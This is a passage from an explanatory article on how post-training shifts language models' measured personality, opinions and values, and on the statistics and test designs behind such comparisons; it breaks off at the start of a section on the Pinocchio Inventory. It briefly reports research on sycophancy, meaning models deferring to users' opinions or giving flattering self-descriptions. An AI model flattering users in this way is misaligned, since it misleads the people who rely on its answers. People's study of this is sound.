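# How Post-Training Shifts a Language Model's Personality, Opinions and Moral Judgments

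## Base models, post-trained models and the tests given to both

A large language model is a neural network that predicts text. Given the start of a document, it assigns a probability to every token (a word or a piece of a word) that could come next, and it writes by drawing from those probabilities one token at a time. Developers turn this network, called the base model, into a chat assistant by training it further to answer questions, follow instructions and refuse some requests. The result is called the post-trained model. When a developer publishes both, anyone can give them the same personality questionnaire, opinion poll or moral dilemma and compare the answers.

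Chat assistants tend to have a recognisable manner. Comparing base models with post-trained ones can help show whether that manner comes from the text the base model learned from or from the training that followed. Words like "personality" and "opinion" here refer to patterns in a model's answers. In *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023) use "opinions" in this way. They do not credit models with opinions of their own, and they read the answers as reflecting the people who helped make the model.

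### From text predictor to assistant

Pretraining comes first and uses most of the computing power. Developers train a network from scratch to predict the next token in web pages, code, mathematics and scientific writing. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on a family of open-source models, attributes most of a model's knowledge and general language ability to this stage. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports pretraining on up to 5.9 trillion tokens. The resulting base model may answer a question or continue with more questions, since text on the internet does both.

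In supervised fine-tuning, developers collect instructions paired with good answers, and the model learns to imitate the answers. It is still trained to predict the next token, but the training text now shows an assistant replying to a user.

In preference optimization, human raters, or a reward model that imitates their ratings, judge one answer better than another, and training makes the better kind more probable. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a reward model scores the model's answers, and the model learns to write answers that score higher. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains on the pairs of answers without a separate reward model. Some developers then add reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable results, such as mathematics and code, as Ettinger and colleagues did for Olmo 3. Their 32-billion-parameter model took about 47 days to pretrain and about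 nine to post-train.

Developers can use preference optimization to train for different preferences. In *K2-Horizon*, the stage has the narrow purpose of stopping small models from repeating themselves in loops, and it trains them on pairs drawn from their own output. Another developer might reward warmth, or caution on political topics. A shift found in one family of models therefore may not appear in another.

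The distinction between base and post-trained models has also become less clear. Many developers now add a midtraining phase, which *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) defines as any phase between pretraining and post-training that uses more specialised data, often including text in instruction format. Ettinger and colleagues put instruction data and worked reasoning into a midtraining mix of 100 billion tokens to prepare the model for post-training, and they released the result as part of the base model. Because such a base model has already seen some assistant-style replies, any shift measured from it may understate the effect of instruction data over the whole of training.

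### Why the comparison needs a matched pair

A matched pair is a base model and a post-trained model built from it. Because both went through the same pretraining, comparing them rules out explanations such as a different selection of web text, a larger network or a later data cut-off. If a questionnaire instead showed that one company's chat model was more agreeable than another company's base model, any of these differences could be the reason, as could post-training.

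Song, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior*, compared four such pairs from the Qwen and Gemma families. They gave both models in each pair identical plain prompts, without the special formatting that chat models normally receive, so the measured shift does not reflect a difference in prompts. *Probing the Structure and Dynamics of LLM Value Expression through Value Conflicts* (2026) compares a single pair, Qwen2.5-32B, using the same scenarios, scoring procedure and judge for both versions. It warns that results from one family cannot support general causal claims about instruction tuning.

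Identifying the base model that a fine-tuned model started from takes some care. The developers of InternLM2 published two plausible candidates, "internlm2-base-7b" and "internlm2-7b", and the second had received additional pretraining. *Coopshift* (2026) uses the first, because the fine-tuned model's documentation lists it as the starting point. Using the second would have subtracted the effect of the additional pretraining from the measured effect of post-training.

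Comparing a base model with its post-trained version measures the combined effect of post-training but cannot show which stage caused a change. For that, researchers need intermediate checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved partway through training. *Coopshift* includes three versions of each of seven model families: base, after supervised fine-tuning, and after preference optimization or a similar final stage. Some models have no released base version, and Ettinger and colleagues point out that Qwen 3 32B is one of them. Outsiders cannot compare a model with its base version if the company keeps the base private, so the evidence comes mostly from open models.

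### The tests

Researchers usually describe personality with the Big Five traits: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. The Big Five Inventory has 44 short descriptions that complete the phrase "I see myself as someone who", for example "is talkative". The respondent rates agreement with each from 1 to 5, a graded format that psychologists call a Likert scale. Sixteen of the items are reverse-scored. Agreement with "tends to be quiet" counts against extraversion, so the scorer turns a 5 into a 1 and a 4 into a 2 before averaging the items for each trait. A respondent that answered 5 to everything would score 3.5 on extraversion instead of 5, so the reversal offers some protection against a model that agrees with every statement. *Personality Traits in Large Language Models* (Serapio-García, Safdari and colleagues, 2023) used this inventory and the longer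 IPIP-NEO, which measures the same traits with 300 statements such as "I value cooperation over competition".

The Dark Triad consists of Machiavellianism (a readiness to manipulate people), narcissism and psychopathy. *Neural fingerprint of the dark triad*, a brain-imaging study, uses a version of the Short Dark Triad questionnaire with nine items for each trait, rated from 1 to 5. One psychopathy item is "Payback needs to be quick and nasty". The people in that study averaged 20.74 on Machiavellianism, which is a sum of nine ratings and comes to about 2.3 per item. *A Comprehensive and Person-Centered View of the Association Between the Dark Triad*, a study of young people, uses a 28-item version and reports each score as an average. Before comparing a model's score with a human norm, a reader has to check whether each is a sum or an average.

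The psychologist Shalom Schwartz proposed ten basic values: power, achievement, hedonism, stimulation, self-direction, universalism, benevolence, tradition, conformity and security. Each of the 40 items in the Portrait Values Questionnaire describes a person, and respondents rate from 1 to 6 how much that person is like them. A benevolence item begins, "It's very important to them to help the people around them." Some respondents give high ratings to everything, so Schwartz's standard procedure subtracts each respondent's average over all ten values from each of their scores, which leaves the priority of each value relative to the others. The ten centred scores always add up to zero, so if a respondent's rating for benevolence alone rises, the other nine values appear to fall.

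Santurkar and colleagues tested models on public opinion using 1,498 multiple-choice questions from the American Trends Panel, a series of polls by the Pew Research Center. One question, about guns, offers answers from "A great deal" to "Not at all", plus the option to refuse. Since the answers don't add up to trait scores, the researchers compare the model's whole distribution of answers with the distribution among American respondents or within one of 60 demographic groups.

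Moral dilemmas present the respondent with two or more actions, each objectionable in some way. In the best-known one, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone diverts it to a track where it will kill one. The score is the probability that the model picks each action or calls it acceptable.

Most of these tests use constrained scoring. The researcher gives the model a question with lettered or numbered options, reads the probability it assigns to each option as the next token, and rescales these probabilities to sum to one. Base models cannot reliably write out an answer in the required form, so this is often the only protocol that works for both a base model and its post-trained version. Rescaling hides how much probability the model gave to the listed options in total, so a model that gave them 2 percent looks the same as one that gave them 98 percent. The results also don't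 always match what a post-trained model writes when it can answer freely. Song and colleagues correlated the value profiles from the two methods for their four instruction-tuned models and got 0.98, 0.88, 0.74 and 0.54.

### How big is a shift?

Post-training can change a model's average answer, the spread of its answers and, on a test with several dimensions, the rank order of those dimensions. Each can change independently, so no single number captures all three. The following example uses invented numbers to show how much these measures can diverge. The question is "How much do you trust your local newspaper?", with four answers numbered 1 to 4.

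| Invented data | A great deal (1) | A fair amount (2) | Not much (3) | Not at all (4) | Average answer | Entropy (bits) | Representativeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 40% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 2.00 | 1.85 | 1 |
| Base model | 35% | 30% | 20% | 15% | 2.15 | 1.93 | 0.95 |
| Post-trained model | 97% | 1% | 1% | 1% | 1.06 | 0.24 | 0.69 |

The most common answer is "A great deal" in every row. A study that recorded only each model's top answer would report no shift.

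The average answer is 1.09 Likert points lower after post-training. Likert points are easy to read, but their size depends on the length of the scale, since one point is a quarter of the range of a five-point scale and a fifth of the range of a six-point one. Averages also don't measure spread, so a model that always chose "A fair amount" would match the human average of 2.00 exactly.

Cohen's d divides the difference between two averages by a standard deviation, so that results from tests with different scales can be compared. The result can depend heavily on which standard deviation is used. In the invented example, the drop gives a d of about −1.0 when divided by the base model's standard deviation, −1.4 with the two pooled, and −3.0 with the post-trained model's. Among people, the standard deviation measures variation between individuals, but for models it is often unclear what it represents.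 Serapio-García and colleagues resampled each model's answers 1,250 times across different short biographies and instructions, so their standard deviation reflects variation between prompts. Song and colleagues, in a related comparison, divided by the spread between the ten values within one profile, and they caution against reading the result as an ordinary Cohen's d.

A difference can also be consistent even when its average d is small. *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2026) measured how well models predict people's choices in psychology experiments, comparing each post-trained model with its own base. Instruction-tuned models did worse by an average d of 0.11, which is below what psychologists usually call a small effect, but the base model did better in almost every direct comparison.

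For two-way choices such as many moral dilemmas, researchers can use log-odds, the natural logarithm of the probability of one answer divided by the probability of the other. An even split gives zero. If the newspaper question is treated as "A great deal" against all other answers, the log-odds rise from −0.62 in the base model to +3.48 in the post-trained one. Log-odds give more weight to changes near 0 and 100 percent. A move from 97 to 99 percent adds about 1.1, while a move from 50 to 52 percent adds less than 0.1. Log-odds therefore make small changes in a nearly certain model easier to see than percentages do, but they can also make those changes look dramatic.

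Entropy measures the spread as the sum, over all the options, of −p log₂ p, where p is an option's probability. With four options it runs from 0 bits, when every answer is the same, to 2 bits, when all four are equally likely. In the example, post-training lowers it from 1.93 bits to 0.24. *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) divides entropy by its maximum to make questions with different numbers of options comparable. Here that gives 0.96 before post-training and 0.12 after. Entropy doesn't depend on which answer the model favours, so it would still be 0.24 bits if the 97 percent were on "Not at all" instead of "A great deal".

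Entropy can also be misleading for base models. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found that models tend to pick whichever option is labelled A, and they corrected for this by averaging over every possible ordering of the answers. A model that always picked A would have zero entropy on any single prompt but maximum entropy after the averaging, even though its choice never depended on the question.

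Representativeness, the measure used by Santurkar and colleagues, compares a model's whole distribution of answers with a human one. It uses the Wasserstein distance, the smallest total movement that turns one distribution into the other, counted as the share of answers moved times the number of steps along the scale. For the invented base model, 5 percent of answers must move three steps, from "Not at all" to "A great deal", a distance of 0.15. For the post-trained model, 29 percent must move one step, 19 percent two steps and 9 percent three steps, a distance of 0.94. Representativeness is one minus the distance divided by its largest possible value (3, with four options), which gives 0.95 for the base model and 0.69 for the post-trained model. The published figure averages this over all the questions.

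The measure counts steps because survey answers have an order. If every human answered "A great deal", a model that always chose "A fair amount" would be off by one step, and one that always chose "Not at all" by three. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, a common alternative, would be the same for both models. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues use it because most of their questions come from the US census and have answers without an order.

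Representativeness leaves out refusals, which Santurkar and colleagues report separately. A bigger problem is that a model can score high either by agreeing with people or by favoring no answer at all. A model that gave each of the four newspaper answers 25 percent, whatever the question, would score 0.83, well above the post-trained model's 0.69. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found this problem in real data. Once they had averaged out the ordering effects, base models' answers were close to uniform, and the models seemed to best represent the groups whose own answers happened to be most evenly spread. Only the entropy of the answers to each question helps to distinguish agreement from the lack of a preferred answer.

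The post-trained row is less exaggerated than it looks. Santurkar and colleagues found that text-davinci-003, an OpenAI model trained with human feedback, typically put more than 99 percent of the probability on a single option. Narrower answers alone would make a model a worse match for a varied population, so Binz and colleagues checked whether narrowing was the only change in their experiments. They reasoned that if post-training had only sharpened the distribution around the same top answer, that answer would have matched people's choices at least as often as before. It matched less often, and they concluded that sharpening cannot be the only cause of the worse match.

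Spearman's rank correlation, written ρ, measures how closely two profiles agree on the order of their dimensions. A value of 1 means the same order, 0 means no relation and −1 means the reverse order. It ignores the size of the scores, so ρ would still be 1 if every Big Five score rose by a full point. It is also coarse for profiles with few dimensions. Swapping two neighbours in the ranking lowers ρ from 1 to 0.9 with five traits, but only to 0.99 with ten values.

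In Song and colleagues' comparison of base and post-trained models, instruction tuning raised Gemma3-27B's benevolence by 1.06 points on the six-point scale, but the ten values stayed in much the same order (ρ of 0.88 between base and post-trained). In the smaller Gemma3-4B, benevolence rose by 2.22 points and ρ was only 0.15. But the base version of Gemma3-4B hardly had any priorities for post-training to overturn. The value that an item was meant to measure explained 19 percent of the variation in its answers, less than the 23 percent expected from randomly assigned labels.

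## Whether a base model gives stable answers

A shift is the post-trained model's score minus the base model's, so it depends equally on both scores, and the base score is usually less stable. A base model continues documents, so it may not answer a questionnaire item at all. After "I see myself as someone who is talkative", it might produce a rating, the next item, or a paragraph on how psychologists built the test. If it does produce a rating, the prompt doesn't specify whose rating it is. The model learned from text by millions of people with different temperaments. It may spread its probability across the ratings they would give, or it may respond to an incidental feature of the prompt, such as which option comes first.

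### Ways of putting the question

Constrained scoring avoids the format problem, but its rescaled percentages can reflect only a small share of the model's predictions. In *Leveraging In-Context Learning for Political Bias Testing of LLMs*, Haller, Vamvas and colleagues (2025) asked the base versions of Llama 3.1 and OLMo political questions and told them to reply "yes" or "no". Usually neither word was among the ten most probable next tokens.

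Researchers can also let the model write and look for an answer in the text. *Social Bias or Social Desirability?* (2026) asked models to rate the same short descriptions that people had rated in a survey, replying with only a number. Base models gave invalid responses significantly more often than instruction-tuned ones. Many did not follow the format or listed several options, and the researchers judged that turning such text into a rating would take too much interpretation. Dropping invalid answers makes the comparison uneven, because it sets nearly all of the instruction-tuned model's answers against a selected part of the base model's.

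Base models have seen many interviews in training. *Emulate or Estimate?* (2026) writes the survey question as an interviewer's line, adds the label "PARTICIPANT:" and lets the model continue, without showing it any answer options. It samples 100 continuations per question and has a judge match each one to a survey option. For the base version of Qwen3-14B, the judge could match 80 to 84 percent of the continuations. To make the model answer as a particular kind of person, the paper adds an exchange before the question in which the participant says "I am a Democrat."

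Sentence completion drops the question altogether. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) uses unfinished sentences because the base model and its post-trained version can both complete them without any change to the prompt. It also warns that a question format may trigger instruction-following habits in the post-trained model, which a researcher could mistake for a difference in attitude. However, someone has to score the open text afterwards.

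Haller and colleagues kept the yes-or-no format and taught it with examples. They gave the model 60 policy questions with the answers of one politician elected to the Swiss parliament, then asked for that politician's answer to one more. They repeated this for every politician (192 before exclusions), averaged the results to get the model's overall tendency, and compared it with the politicians' actual answers. With the examples, the base models put their probability on "yes" and "no". Random answers steadied the base models about as well as real ones, so the examples mainly taught the format. But swapping real answers for random ones sometimes reversed the direction of a model's measured bias, and the last example had an especially strong influence.

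The remaining choice is whether to use the chat template, the special markers that separate a user's turn from the assistant's. Song and colleagues left it out for both models, which keeps the prompts identical but tests the post-trained model outside its normal setting. Haller and colleagues formatted the questions as user messages and the answers as assistant messages throughout. No format is neutral, so a shift that appears under only one is weak evidence about the model.

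### Reliability on personality questionnaires

Psychologists call a questionnaire reliable when its items hang together. The usual index is Cronbach's alpha:

α = k/(k − 1) × (1 − sum of the item variances / variance of the total score)

Here k is the number of items. If the items are unrelated, the variance of the total equals the sum of the item variances and alpha is zero. If people who agree with one extraversion item tend to agree with the others, the variance of the total exceeds that sum and alpha rises toward 1. Alpha is negative when items that should go together are negatively correlated.

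Serapio-García and colleagues computed alpha for the IPIP-NEO across the 1,250 combinations of biography and instructions that they gave each model. They required at least 0.70 on alpha and on two related indices. They also correlated each trait score with the score for the same trait on the Big Five Inventory, since combinations that score high on one test of extraversion should also score high on the other.

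| Base and post-trained model | Alpha, base | Alpha, post-trained | Agreement between the two tests, base | Agreement, post-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM 62B, Flan-PaLM 62B | −0.55 to 0.67 | 0.84 to 0.96 | 0.05 | 0.87 |
| Llama 2 7B, Chat | 0.03 to 0.05 | 0.76 to 0.85 | −0.01 | 0.59 |
| Llama 2 13B, Chat | 0.00 to 0.07 | 0.87 to 0.93 | −0.01 | 0.82 |
| Llama 2 70B, Chat | 0.07 or lower | 0.81 to 0.93 | 0.00 | 0.80 |
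| Mistral 7B, Instruct | 0.03 to 0.12 | 0.29 to 0.53 | 0.03 | 0.28 |

Llama 2-Chat 7B passed the alpha threshold on all five traits, while the base Llama 2 70B, with ten times as many parameters, scored close to zero on four and below zero on openness. Scores did not improve with size among the base models, but they did among the instruction-tuned ones. Mistral 7B Instruct stayed below the threshold on every trait, so post-training did not guarantee a passing score.

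The base scores look even worse given the length of the test. With 60 items per trait, an average correlation of only 0.06 between items gives an alpha of 0.8. An alpha of 0.07 implies an average correlation of about 0.001.

Alpha measures whether differences between respondents are consistent, and here the "respondents" are 1,250 prompts given to one model, so a low alpha does not prove that a base model answers at random. A base model that ignored the biographies and gave the same answers every time would have an alpha near zero, or an undefined one. PaLM 62B came fairly close to this, with identical Big Five Inventory scores at the 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles within each trait. The prompts also told the model to "respond in a way that matches this description", and base models are not trained to follow instructions. The coefficients do show that these base models did not answer consistently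 as the person described. For a shift between two averages, it matters more whether a base model's average profile would be the same on another day with other prompts, which alpha does not measure.

Agreeableness was an exception in the PaLM results. It had the highest alpha of the base model's five traits, 0.67, and the base model's agreeableness scores were related to its scores on an aggression questionnaire much as they are in people. For this trait, model size mattered more than instruction tuning in the PaLM family. The peer-reviewed version, *A psychometric framework for evaluating and shaping personality traits* (*Nature Machine Intelligence*, 2025), keeps the main conclusion that the evidence for reliable scores is stronger in larger and instruction-tuned models.

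### Option order, labels and the census

Surveys can go wrong in a more basic way if the model responds to the layout of the options rather than their content. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues gave 43 models, with 110 million to 175 billion parameters, 25 questions from the US Census Bureau's 2019 American Community Survey. People's answers are much more spread out on some of these questions than on others. They divide almost evenly on sex, but nearly all answer "No" when asked whether they have given birth in the past year. The spread of a base model's answers, measured as entropy, depended on the model's size and hardly at all on the question, so it was about the same for these two.

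When the researchers shuffled the options, every model showed a preference for label A, or A-bias, and models with a few billion parameters or fewer often chose A almost regardless of which answer it stood for. Reversing the two answers to the question about sex would have changed GPT-2's apparent population from mostly one sex to mostly the other.

They suspected that the cause was that many English sentences begin with "A". So they relabelled option B as "I", another common first word, and small models switched to choosing I. Using letters that are about equally common, such as R, S and N, reduced the labelling bias somewhat, but the models' answers then depended more on an option's position in the list.

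Averaging over the possible answer orders removes the effect of order, but it left the base models with near-uniform answers. Their normalised entropy was about 1 for every question and every model size. Because the models' answer distributions hardly change, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, where a lower number means a closer match, depends mostly on the group's distribution. This makes base models appear closest to evenly divided groups. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one group splits 60 to 40 on a yes-or-no question and another splits 90 to 10. A model that picks each answer half the time has a divergence of 0.03 bits from the first group and 0.74 from the second, so it appears to represent the first group far better, though it has no information about either.

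An even split could be a sensible reply to a census form, since a language model has no sex, income or commute. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis on the American Trends Panel and two international opinion surveys, and found the same relationship. Santurkar and colleagues had found base models closest to people with lower incomes, moderates, and Protestants or Catholics. These groups had the most evenly spread answers in their respective categories. Widowed people and those over 65, whom the models had seemed to represent poorly, had the least even answers.

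After the same averaging, the entropy of instruction-tuned models' answers varied much more from question to question than that of base models, so the content of the question had begun to matter. However, their A-bias was about as strong as in base models, and their answers did not move consistently closer to the census. Instruction tuning clearly reduced the distance only among the larger models. GPT-4 came closest to the human answers, but its answers were nearer to the census than to an even split on only 6 of the 25 questions. On this evidence, post-training gives a model definite answers, but not necessarily those of any human population.

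Other models favour the last option. *QSTN* (2025), a paper on software for giving questionnaires to models, cites earlier experiments in which all nine models tested favoured an option when it came last. Llama-3.1-8B chose the same answer more than 20 times as often when it came last as when it came first. *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026) reversed the answer scale for half of its samples from a small instruction-tuned model, Phi-3-mini, and found that average answers moved by about 0.20 on a scale from 0 to 1. That is almost as large as the sizeable rise in Gemma3-27B's benevolence score that Song and colleagues measured, about 0.21 of the scale's range. If the base and post-trained models favour different positions, subtracting one model's score from the other's will not cancel the order effect.

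### Changes of wording

Survey researchers have documented for decades that people are also sensitive to the form of a question. People tend to agree with statements they are given and to prefer options near the top of a written list. In *Do LLMs exhibit human-like response biases?*, Tjuatja, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested whether models share five of these tendencies. They paired each original question with a version modified in a way that shifts people's answers, and drew 50 answers per question from each model. They also made three kinds of changes that should not affect people's answers: typing errors, two letters swapped within a word, and the middle letters of a word scrambled. A human-like model's answers would shift in the same direction as people's after the first group of changes and stay the same after the second.

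None of the nine models reacted only to the wording changes that affect people. The base Llama 2 70B came closest, but harmless changes such as misspellings still moved its answers significantly for three of the five types of question. The Llama 2 chat models reacted less than their base versions to the wording changes that affect people, and more to misspellings. In 23 of the 29 settings where a misspelling significantly affected both the base and chat versions, the effect was larger in the chat version. On average it was 81 percent larger.

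Llama 2 70B also had the highest representativeness of the nine, but the two rankings differed below it. Two versions of GPT-3.5 had almost identical representativeness but reacted very differently to wording, while the 7B and 13B chat models were alike on both. The two measures can disagree because a wide spread of answers can raise representativeness, whereas a response bias is a change between two distributions, and a wide spread does not predict which way the answers will move when the question changes. In people, strong opinions are harder to move by rewording, but in seven of the nine models, certainty had no detectable relation to the size of the change.

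The results of Haller and colleagues point the same way. They wrote 50 paraphrases of each of their seven target questions and measured how much the bias score varied across them, in percentage points. With the 60 examples in the prompt, the figure was 4.6 for the base Llama 3.1 8B and 16.2 for its instruction-tuned version. At 70B, it was 4.3 for the base model and 14.5 for the tuned one. But much of the base models' steadiness came from giving answers that changed little between questions and respondents. The 70B base model's average probability of "yes" was 55 percent, with a standard deviation of 9 points across questions and respondents, compared with 41 points after instruction tuning. It predicted 54.5 percent of the politicians' answers correctly, fewer than the 61.6 percent it would have got by always giving the majority answer. The OLMo base model was steadier still, at 1.9, because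 it answered "no" all 1,222 times.

How much a model's answers vary across prompts therefore doesn't show on its own whether the model has an opinion. A base model's answers can vary little because they stay near the midpoint between "no" and "yes", while a post-trained model can answer each phrasing firmly and still switch from "no" to "yes" when the phrasing changes.

### Noise or a starting point

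These findings support a serious objection to measuring shifts at all. If a base model's answers are spread almost evenly across a five-point scale, its average will be about 3 on every trait, and the shift will be about the post-trained score minus 3. We would then learn no more from a 1.2-point rise in agreeableness than from the post-trained model's score of 4.2, and neither would show that the base model had a character that post-training changed. The objection is strongest for the Llama 2 and Mistral base models on personality questionnaires, and for single-question surveys with lettered options.

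Some base models produce similar profiles when the test changes. In Song and colleagues' comparison, the order of Gemma3-27B's values matched the post-trained model's order so closely that it is very unlikely to be noise. Random answers are also unlikely to explain the advantage that Binz and colleagues found for base models in predicting people's choices. Haller and colleagues' results are more mixed. Both Llama 3.1 base models overestimated the politicians' support for having one parent stay at home full-time, by 18 points at 8B and 21 at 70B, while both instruction-tuned versions underestimated it, by 29 and 27. The agreement between sizes suggests a real change of direction. But 70 percent of the politicians disagreed with the statement, so a base model that stayed near 50 percent would overestimate support by about 20 points anyway. The base models may therefore have had no clear opinion,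 whereas the instruction-tuned models clearly disagreed with the statement.

Whether a base model gives stable answers depends on the model and the test. The failures come mostly from older or smaller models and from prompts that demand a labelled choice. Larger models do better, as do tasks with enough context to make clear what kind of answer should follow. Base models that have seen instruction data in midtraining may also handle questionnaires better than Llama 2 did, but their answers can be readable without being stable.

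### What a credible comparison has to check

Researchers can test for the noise problem in each pair of models before subtracting one model's scores from the other's. The first step is to report how often each model gives a usable answer or, with constrained scoring, the total probability it puts on the listed options.

Both models then need to be given every item in more than one layout. *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025), for example, asks how important religion is with the scale running from "Very important" to "Not at all important" and again in reverse, and it asks for the option's number in one version and its full text in another. Averaging over the two directions removes much of the order effect, but the gap between them is worth reporting too, because a shift between the models that is smaller than that gap could come from the layout.

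Agreement between two wordings isn't enough to show that a model's answers are stable. *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* (2026), which follows models' deference to users' opinions through training, found that Olmo 3 7B Instruct gave nearly the same item-by-item pattern under two wordings of the opinion (an agreement of 0.92), but the pattern's reliability between two orders of the answers was −0.01. The wordings agreed because both reflected the model's ordinary answers to the questions, which depended on the order.

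The same study includes a final model in its main comparisons only if it passes a reliability check. The researchers correlate the item scores from one half of the data with those from the other, then adjust the correlation r to 2r/(1 + r), a standard correction for using only half the data at a time. They require a median adjusted correlation of at least 0.5, which corresponds to a raw correlation of about 0.33, and a minimum amount of the behaviour. In a matched pair, the base model should have to pass a similar check.

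Passing this test is not enough, because the OLMo model that always said "no" had almost perfectly reproducible scores. The base model's answers also have to vary with the content of the questions, and they have to predict something outside the test better than an even spread of answers or a single fixed answer would. If a base model fails, the researcher can still report the post-trained model's score but can't call it a shift, because there is no measured starting point.

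## Personality questionnaires and statements about one's own feelings

Two studies have given questionnaires about temperament and feelings to enough pairs of models, each a base model and its post-trained version, to look for a consistent shift. *The Personality Illusion* (Han, Kocielnik and colleagues, 2025) tested six pairs and found that post-trained models describe themselves as more open, more agreeable and less neurotic than their base models. *The Two-Process Theory of Machine Self-Report* (Plisiecki, Chmielewski and colleagues, 2026) tested 67 pairs and found a large rise in claims to warmth and meaning, which broadly agrees with the first study's results for pleasant traits. Unlike the first study, it found little change in unpleasant traits, with hardly any average change in claims to distress.

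### Six pairs on the Big Five Inventory

Han and colleagues tested Llama 3.2 3B, Llama 3 8B, Qwen2.5 1.5B and 7B, Mistral 7B and OLMo 2 7B. They gave the base and post-trained versions of each model the Big Five Inventory and the Self-Regulation Questionnaire, which asks about self-control and pursuing goals. They put every item to every model 27 times, with three runs for each combination of three system prompts (an empty one, "You are a helpful assistant" and "Respond to instructions") and three temperatures, which set how randomly the model chooses each token. For base models, they ended the prompt with "My rating is" so that a number would be the natural continuation.

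On average, post-trained models scored higher than base models on openness, agreeableness and self-regulation, and lower on neuroticism. To test these differences, the researchers used a logistic regression to predict whether a set of trait scores came from a base model or a post-trained one.

| Trait | Coefficient | p-value | Odds ratio per standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 1.48 | below 0.001 | 4.4 |
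| Agreeableness | 0.74 | 0.041 | 2.1 |
| Extraversion | −0.12 | 0.739 | 0.89 |
| Conscientiousness | −0.61 | 0.089 | 0.54 |
| Neuroticism | −1.20 | 0.003 | 0.30 |

The confidence interval for agreeableness runs from 0.03 to 1.44, so that result is barely significant. The 324 completed questionnaires, 27 from each of 12 models, cover only six pairs of models, which is a small sample for a claim about post-training in general.

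### What the coefficients measure

Han and colleagues write that post-trained models typically score about 1.5 standard deviations higher in openness, half a standard deviation higher in agreeableness and one standard deviation lower in neuroticism. These figures are coefficients that measure changes in log-odds, although the wording suggests they are values of Cohen's d.

The regression has this form, with every trait measured in standard deviations:

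log-odds that the model is post-trained = constant + 1.48 × openness + 0.74 × agreeableness − 0.12 × extraversion − 0.61 × conscientiousness − 1.20 × neuroticism + a term for self-regulation

The coefficient of 1.48 means that if two completed questionnaires match on everything except openness, and one scores a standard deviation higher, the odds that it came from a post-trained model are e^1.48, or 4.4, times as high as for the other. The regression predicts the group from the scores, so this coefficient does not measure a shift, which is the difference in scores between the groups.

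The two quantities are also on different scales. The averages of two equal-sized groups can differ by at most two standard deviations, if the standard deviation is calculated from all the scores together, whereas a logistic coefficient has no upper limit. Elsewhere in the same paper, a prompt that tells models to be agreeable produces a coefficient of 3.95 for agreeableness.

A regression coefficient can be converted into a gap in standard deviations in a simplified case. If openness were the only trait in the regression, and its scores followed bell curves of the same width in both groups, a gap of D standard deviations would give a coefficient of D / (1 − D²/4). Coefficients of 1.48, 0.74 and −1.20 would then correspond to gaps of about 1.06, 0.66 and −0.94 standard deviations. The gap in openness would therefore be about a third smaller than Han and colleagues state, and the gap in agreeableness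 somewhat larger.

The real regression has six correlated traits, so even this conversion fails. Each coefficient describes what a trait adds once the regression already has the other five. In an invented example, two traits have scores that correlate at 0.6 within each group, and post-trained models score 1 standard deviation higher on trait X and 0.6 higher on trait Y. The coefficient for X is 1.0 and the coefficient for Y is zero, because Y rises only as much as its correlation with X predicts. The check for overlapping traits that Han and colleagues ran would not have flagged this case. The results for extraversion and conscientiousness therefore show only that neither trait helps to tell the two kinds of model apart once the others are known. Post-training may still have changed both traits.

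The paper's plot of average scores supports the direction of the changes in openness, agreeableness and neuroticism. The text gives the sizes of these changes only through the regression, so 1.48, 0.74 and −1.20 should not be listed with other studies' shifts in a table of effect sizes.

### Less variation and more coherence

Post-trained models also gave more consistent answers when Han and colleagues repeated the questions. The variance fell significantly for openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, neuroticism and self-regulation, but not for agreeableness (p = 0.54).

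The paper gives two sizes for this fall. The introduction puts it at 40.0 percent for the Big Five and 45.1 percent for self-regulation, while a figure caption gives 60 to 66 percent. The difference is probably not explained by the introduction using standard deviation and the caption using variance. That conversion would turn 40 percent into 64 percent, but it would turn 45.1 percent into 70 percent, which is outside the caption's range. The caption also names the median absolute deviation, the typical distance of an answer from the middle one, which involves no squaring. The direction of the fall is therefore safe to cite, but not its size.

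The researchers then tested whether the traits relate to self-regulation as they do in people, who tend to report better self-regulation if they score high on conscientiousness and low on neuroticism. In the post-trained models, all five traits were related to self-regulation, neuroticism negatively and the other four positively. In the base models, only conscientiousness and agreeableness were, and more weakly. Han and colleagues describe the post-trained pattern as a more consolidated personality profile. A model that gave the more flattering answer to every item would produce much the same pattern, because its flattering answers would be correlated with each other.

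### One dimension behind 45 questionnaires

That alternative has some support from chat models. In *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses*, Plisiecki, Siudaj and colleagues (2026) gave 50 models 45 human questionnaires covering personality, emotion regulation, empathy, values and well-being. They reduced each questionnaire to one score per model, then used principal component analysis to find the directions along which the models differ most. The first direction accounted for 47.1 percent of the variance across the 45 scores, and the second for 12.0 percent. The researchers named the first the Pinocchio dimension.

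Models at the high end of the dimension agree more readily with statements about bodily sensations and distress. Closely related models can score very differently. GPT-5.4 scored 1.42, while GPT-5.4 Pro scored −10.34, the lowest of all. Three psychology interns rated about 300 of the statements, without seeing any model's answers, to help find out what the dimension reflects. Statements about inner life were associated with higher scores on the dimension, and statements that make a person look good with lower ones. Looking good had the larger weight in a joint analysis (−0.41 against 0.23), but all six rated properties together explained only 22 percent of the variation between statements. A model's scores on empathy and anxiety scales may therefore partly reflect the same habit of answering. The study included no matched pairs, and it proposed only as a hypothesis that post-training creates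 the dimension.

### An inventory for matched pairs

*The Two-Process Theory of Machine Self-Report* tests that hypothesis. Plisiecki and colleagues reanalyzed the same answers and found that the single dimension splits into two. They wrote a 48-item questionnaire, the Pinocchio Inventory, to measure the two separately. They label the scales A and B, which are easier to remember as the distress scale and the warmth scale.

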